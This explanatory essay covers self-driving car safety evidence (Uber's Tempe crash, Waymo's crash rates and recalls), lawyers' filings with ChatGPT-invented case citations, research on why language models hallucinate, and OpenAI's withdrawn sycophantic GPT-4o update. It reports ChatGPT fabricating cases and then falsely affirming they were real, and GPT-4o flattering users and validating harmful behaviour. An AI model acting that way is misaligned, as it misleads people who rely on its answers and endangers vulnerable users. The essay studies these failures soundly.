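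The board's findings support a harsher view of Uber than its stated probable cause does. Uber could have foreseen that operators would become inattentive, yet its design relied on an attentive operator in an emergency. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The board recommended that companies testing self-driving cars be required to submit a safety assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Submission was voluntary at the time.

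### How many miles would prove a car safe

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. This record contained almost no information about the risk of a death, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure that risk.

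Let r be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. It needs a run without deaths so long that cars as deadly as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

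Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate a required test distance of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If someone dies during the test, the required distance increases.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than human drivers' |
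|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 people would die at the human rate. The formula also assumes that neither the cars nor the driving conditions change during the test. Companies revise their software often, so miles driven with an old version count towards a new one only if the revision did not make anything worse.

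Less severe crashes are easier to study because they happen more often. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the places where it operates. At that rate, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a self-driving car is no worse than a human driver in this respect. A company can therefore have strong evidence about injuries long before it has good evidence about deaths.

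### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its cars use lidar, radar and cameras and operate only within approved areas. Nobody inside has to supervise the car, which removes the kind of complacency that contributed to the Tempe crash. The car can send questions to human assistants elsewhere. Waymo argues that its cars are safe by citing their overlapping sensors, its internal safety boards that can restrict the fleet, and its crash record.

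The best independent evidence is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's overall rates, which are in the table below. Waymo's own figures cover many more miles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports the total for five metropolitan areas, and the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) gives the results for Phoenix alone.

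| Who calculated it | Waymo's miles | What it counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | crashes with injuries | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, Phoenix only | 68.6 million, to December 2025 | crashes with injuries | 0.58 | 1.98 |

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to the 82% that Waymo calculates for its longer period. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). That result is probably based on few crashes, because Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025.

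Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect of human drivers, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58, a gap much too large to be due to chance. But Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic notes. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a one in five chance of having at most one. Federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. The Waymo may well not have been at fault, but the human rate includes such deaths too.

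The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. It starts from police reports, then corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without this correction, its cars would still have about three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human rate also varies from place to place, as the Phoenix figures show, so a company could improve its apparent record by comparing its cars with drivers in a more dangerous area. Waymo tries to avoid this by using data on human crashes from its own service areas. Its cars also often travel empty between rides, which leaves fewer people inside to injure, but this cannot explain the 93% reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians.

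Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports other objections. Some critics argue that Waymo compares new cars with expensive sensors to a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that much of the safety gain may come from automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to let Waymo's cars replace some of its current traffic. Safety engineer Phil Koopman objects that company dashboards of averages can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. IIHS president David Harkey considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

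Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes over six months, a figure critics can also cite. The reporting rules count any physical contact with a person, vehicle or object. Only about 11% of the collisions between June 2025 and May 2026 caused an injury.

### Cars that would not wait for school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while students were getting off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation the next month and considered similar earlier incidents very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

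The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by 20 November, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

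Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to software released in August 2025, which had a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that stopped the software from ranking getting out of the way above waiting for the bus.

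The school bus defect shows the limits of accumulated miles as evidence. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the defect. The defect affected the whole fleet, whereas a human driver's misjudgment of a school bus doesn't spread to 3,000 other drivers. Waymo could also correct the whole fleet within two weeks, which isn't possible with human drivers.

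But the violations continued after the correction. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) quotes a letter in which the Austin school district complained of five more violations after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but Austin recorded a twentieth citation by 1 December, after Waymo had finished installing it. The August release may not have caused all the earlier violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six incidents since May.

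The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later violations, which a human assistant caused. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

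Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally, one of them directly behind the Waymo, so a fair assessment of Waymo would require comparing how often its cars and human drivers do this. But the incident also shows that human review can fail as a remedy for uncertain software, since the car would have done better to stay stopped than to rely on the human reviewer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo told Reuters, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging,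 but the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

The inquiry will also look for the causes of the later violations. The recall corrected one way a car could pass a bus, and the January incident shows there was at least one other. Separately, NHTSA is investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours in January 2026. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

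### Roadworks and the freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and its cars soon had trouble with roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June 2026 to recall 3,871 cars. The filing describes 13 incidents. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

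Waymo said this happened because its software sometimes did not recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving after both groups of incidents and changed the software to recognise roadworks better and slow down near them. It began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

That remedy also failed. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department as calling the repeated entries into active roadworks "an imminent hazard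 to public safety". The department noted that the cars had failed again despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. It will keep the ban in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, though it continued to test on freeways with people behind the wheel. It says that the recent freeway incidents in construction zones caused no collisions or injuries. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Both facts are compatible with the ban, because workers in a closed lane have little protection from a car that enters at speed, and a low average crash rate does not show how close such a car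 came to hitting them. Most of the miles behind Waymo's safety statistics are also of limited use here because they were driven on city streets, not freeways.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had not finished a remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer and then lost sight of them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) adds that crossing traffic had blocked the car's view and that the car moved forward although the officer had told it to stop. Earlier in the year, Waymo had recalled its software because cars on faster roads could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to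 NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Perception and the decisions built on it

In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its label for a woman with a bicycle. Better recognition would have helped, but other design decisions made the changing labels so dangerous. The software discarded her earlier positions, assumed that bicycles follow lanes and pedestrians use crosswalks, and waited a second before acting. A more cautious design could have slowed for an unidentified object moving towards the car's path, even with the same uncertain perception.

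Several of Waymo's failures also occurred after the sensors had worked correctly. The cars that drove on past school buses had first slowed or stopped for them. The car that moved off at the junction had obeyed the officer's signal only while he was in view. A person knows that an officer's order still applies when a lorry passes in front of him. The car's failure resembles the loss of the woman's earlier positions in Tempe, and it gives some support to Marcus and Davis's case for explicit knowledge.

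But explicit knowledge alone does not make a car safe. Uber's assumptions about bicycles and crosswalks appear to have been design choices rather than patterns a network learned from data, and they were wrong for the woman in Tempe. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was sensible on its own, but caused violations when it took precedence over the duty to wait. Engineers who write down what a car should know also have to decide which rule prevails in a conflict, and retest the result whenever they change another part of the software.

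Waymo's record is strong evidence against the view that learned perception must make a car more dangerous than a human driver. It is harder to say how much of Waymo's success comes from better perception and how much from engineering and restricted routes, because no experiment has separated them. The engineering differences between Uber and Waymo are easier to see. Uber rarely looked at the recordings of its operators, while Waymo found the school-bus defect by monitoring its fleet and twice took its cars off freeways before a regulator ordered it to. But monitoring did not ensure that the repairs worked. In both the school-bus and roadworks cases, violations continued and outside authorities stepped in.

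### "Perhaps a decade or so away"

In 2019 Marcus and Davis thought self-driving cars were "perhaps a decade or so away". If they meant driverless taxis open to the public in some cities, the forecast was much too cautious, because Waymo opened such a service the following year. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and was providing over 500,000 paid rides a week.

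If they meant a car that can drive wherever a competent person can, the decade has three years left and the forecast could still prove right or even optimistic. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they drive without human help only in particular places and conditions. The stopped buses, flooded lanes, closed ramps and hand signals are the kind of edge cases Marcus expected to cause trouble, and he was right that they would keep appearing as the cars went to more places. Despite them, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the cities where it operates.

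## Language models that invent facts: the false court citations

A large language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Engineers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Court filings are an unusually good record of the problem because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and judges publish what happened when a case did not exist.

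### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what Schwartz did next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

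Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases through its research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for filing a lawsuit. Its answer supported this in general terms but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up.

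The invented decisions looked authentic at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number, a volume and page in the law reports, and the names of three real judges. But the docket number and page belonged to other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The decision began with the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then switched to the claims of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

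Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find most of them. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it, but did not say so. When the court ordered Schwartz and LoDuca to produce the decisions, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that the cases were real and were in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. In May he suggested to the court that these answers had misled him. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Whichever account is true, the question was useless as a check, because ChatGPT produced its answer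 the same way it had produced the cases, without looking anything up.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He faulted the lawyers for not checking the AI tool's output and for standing by the cases after others questioned them, but he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

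### From one case to two thousand

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about such filings from around the world. It contained 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal software company, reports 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) also puts the total above 2,000. Between May and October 2026, the list grew by about five cases a day.

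Charlotin's database counts decisions, and it normally includes one only if the court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. Charlotin told the American radio network NPR that he suspected there were many more cases. The database also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The growth in recorded cases could come from wider use of AI, more suspicious judges or better reporting, so it does not show that the models have become less accurate.

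Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict that found people without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the American cases. These people benefit most from a free chatbot but are also the least able to check its answers. Lawyers keep making the same mistake, too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer in September 2026 after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal.

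In November the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients before it. Her submissions cited cases that did not exist, fictitious paragraphs of real judgments, and real judgments that contradicted her argument. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) quotes the court's view that a "cursory" look at its database would have exposed many of the errors.

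AI fabrications have also appeared outside legal work. In May 2026 the American filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is true. A week later, after The New York Times asked him about suspicious quotations, he acknowledged that AI tools had invented or misattributed several of them. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett were among those who objected to quotations the book attributed to them. Rosenbaum had marked the material that came from AI and sent it to a fact-checker, who missed some of the errors. One reason may be that fact-checkers usually assume a writer has copied a direct quotation from its source.

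### Why pretraining produces false statements

Developers first train a language model on text (pretraining), which produces a base model. They then train it further to make it an assistant (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) find a cause of hallucination in each stage.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text it learns from, and parts of that text follow patterns. For example, a citation to an American federal case has the names of the parties, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page number and a year. This form appears so often in the training text that a model rarely gets it wrong. But no pattern determines which case is on page 1339 of volume 925, so a model has to memorise it. One would expect a model that had learned the form of citations, but had not memorised which case is on that page, to produce a citation like *Varghese*.

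Kalai and colleagues analyse such arbitrary facts using birthdays. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen only once to predict how often new ones will appear. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once, about 20% of further statements from the same source can be expected to concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't include. A model might memorise a birthday after a single mention, but it can only guess one it has never seen, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it states birthdays as often as its training text does, it will get about 20% of them wrong.

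The full result sets a minimum for the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would make errors at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than s, so the formula gives no useful minimum error rate.

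Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which links writing statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true, half are false ones chosen at random, and the task is to tell which are valid. A language model can serve as the judge if the tester accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. With V as the number of valid statements, the result is

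error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 5% of the false statements and wrongly rejects 15% of the true ones, and so misjudges 10% of the statements overall.

- Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/E. Together these make up 5% of all false statements, so they account for at least 5% of what the model writes.
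- The true statements it rejects make up 15% of the training text. A calibrated model also takes about 15% of its own output from statements below the threshold. But the true ones there have tiny probabilities, so if false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 15% is false.

The total is about 20%, or twice the error rate in judging.

Calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The δ in the formulas measures calibration in a weaker sense, by comparing how often the training text and the model's own text fall above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the two rates differed, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

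The general result also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can therefore avoid some hallucinations without learning new facts. However, the formulas assume that the training text has no errors, while real training text contains many errors that a model can repeat.

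### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it does not know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. If the question asks for someone's birthday, a model that guesses at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines to answer has none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher.

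Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

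This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

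(Kalai and colleagues' text gives a cost of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The right threshold depends on the use. A lawyer who thinks one invented case does as much harm as 99 genuine ones do good should want a threshold of 99%. Someone looking for quiz ideas might be happy with 50%. One model can serve both if the instructions state the threshold, but a model that has to guess it will be too bold for one or too timid for the other. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers competing on the main leaderboards have little reason to care about a separate hallucination test.

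Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but not that benchmarks are the main reason models guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and developers like OpenAI decide what to reward in training. Training models on user approval may also encourage guessing, because users may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance.

### Measured rates, and why they disagree

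In the best-known measurement in law, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 legal questions to commercial research tools in 2024. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), searched a database of legal documents before answering. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, and GPT-4, without the databases, in 43%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the range for the commercial tools. The vendors have since changed their products, so these figures are out of date, but they disproved claims at the time that searching real documents had eliminated the problem.

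In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but not all of these problems were invented facts. The most common fault, in 31% of answers, was a missing, misleading or wrong source. Serious inaccuracies, which include outdated information as well as inventions, affected 20%.

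A third kind of test uses short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 of them. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% correctly, the best result at the time, but had a "hallucination rate" of 88%. The company calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. When Gemini did not know an answer, it nearly always gave a false one instead of declining. It gave false answers to about 41% of all 6,000 questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of about 50%. If accuracy stayed about the same, the newer model gave false answers to fewer than a quarter of the questions.

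Published rates therefore differ partly because they count different things. The choice of questions matters at least as much. The same model will have a high rate on a test of obscure facts and a low rate on a test of famous ones. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training text. Access to search also changes the rate. A lawyer can't take any of these percentages as the chance that the next citation is false. Estimating that chance would require a test on the lawyer's own kind of question, with the same tool and settings, for much the same reason that a hospital can't rely on a sepsis model's accuracy measured elsewhere.

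### Searching, checking and declining

The most common remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents, adds the passages it finds to the user's question, and has the model answer from them. The model then relies less on memory, which helps with rare facts in particular. But the search can return the wrong document, or the model can misstate what a relevant document says. Kalai and colleagues also point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards making up an answer when the search finds nothing conclusive.

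LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings suggests that automatic checking could catch about three quarters of them. In 53% of the errors, the cited case did not exist, which a lookup in a legal database would reveal. Another 20% were false quotations, which a program can find by searching the text of the opinion. The rest misrepresented a real case, and to catch those, someone has to read the opinion and understand what it decided.

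Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. Such a tool is useful to the extent that it consults something other than a language model's memory. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT failed because the answer came from that memory, and repeated AI review also failed in a recent trademark case. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes how a New York lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. After he filed two more documents with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case as a result. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

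A review by the same model or a similar one is not independent of the original error, much as a witness who picks the face recognition program's candidate from a lineup does not provide independent evidence. It is also doubtful how far courts can rely on lawyers to check citations, because every lawyer in these cases already had a duty to do so, and the penalties had been in the news since 2023.

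A model can also learn to decline to answer. When OpenAI published Kalai and colleagues' paper, it compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. The last two rows of the table apply the scoring rule to the results of that comparison.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
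| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher under ordinary scoring although it gave almost three times as many false answers. This is good evidence that leaderboards can hide a large improvement in dependability, and that a model can decline much more often while losing few correct answers. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain. The newer model was still far too confident. It was right in only 22 of the 48 cases it answered, and with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer it scored worse than a program that declines every question.

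### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Some researchers and journalists have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. The claim has a mathematical basis in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version of the result about facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, later replied that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers the questions in its database, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is consistent with their theorem because it does not match the distribution of ordinary text and so is not calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

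The theorem also defines truth differently than a lawyer would. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework behind it, a fact is whatever belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia. The definition would count a correct new legal argument as a hallucination, but not a popular falsehood repeated from the training text. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version avoids part of this problem by sorting statements into valid ones and errors and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones.

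The reply refutes the claim that hallucination is unavoidable in every language system, but its counterexample would be of little use as an assistant. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, finds that for broad classes of languages, models that go beyond their training data either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The practical question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid most of the false ones. The SimpleQA results suggest that the first large reduction in false answers requires giving up few useful ones. Earlier research has also found that the internal activity of language models contains information about whether their answers are correct, which developers could use to reduce errors.

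Kalai and colleagues' analysis weakens one argument for Marcus and Davis's stronger claim and supports another. It applies to any system that fits the distribution of a body of text, whether or not the system uses neural networks or predicts the next word, so the fault is not specific to deep learning. But it implies that fitting text more closely will not stop a model from making claims about facts it has had no chance to learn. A developer can avoid this problem for case citations by letting the system cite only decisions it has found in a complete database, but no comparable list exists of what each decision means for a new dispute.

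## The ChatGPT update that was withdrawn for flattering users

A language model can give a bad answer even when it has the information for a good one, because its training has rewarded answers that please people. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this excessive agreement with users or flattery. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

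### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

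OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

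### How a reward for approval can win

After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of good answers and then trains it with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

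OpenAI combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. Answer A explains the main flaw and has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. Answer B praises the plan and has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. The reward is

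reward = q × quality + w × approval

where q and w are the weights that engineers give to the two signals. With q at 1, the results are:

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | neither |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | B |

B wins once w, the weight on approval, is above 0.5. If w starts at 0, two changes that each add 0.3 would pass separate tests because A still wins at 0.3, but together they raise w to 0.6 and B wins. Weakening the quality signal, q, can also make B win. At w = 0.4, A wins when q is 1 but loses if q falls to 0.7.

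OpenAI's diagnosis is similar. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and did not publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data.

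User approval is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. It is often a good one, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It fails when the answer users like most is not the most helpful one. Russell and Christian warn in their books that a system can pursue its stated objective well and still not do what people want.

### Why good test results did not help

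The model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The company then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

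No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. The update had good test results but left a few testers with unfavorable impressions. OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

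The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing, user approval. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win approval should do well on those measures even if its advice is bad, much as a network that relies on a hospital's mark can pass a held-out test. The testers' unease was better evidence because it did not come from user approval.

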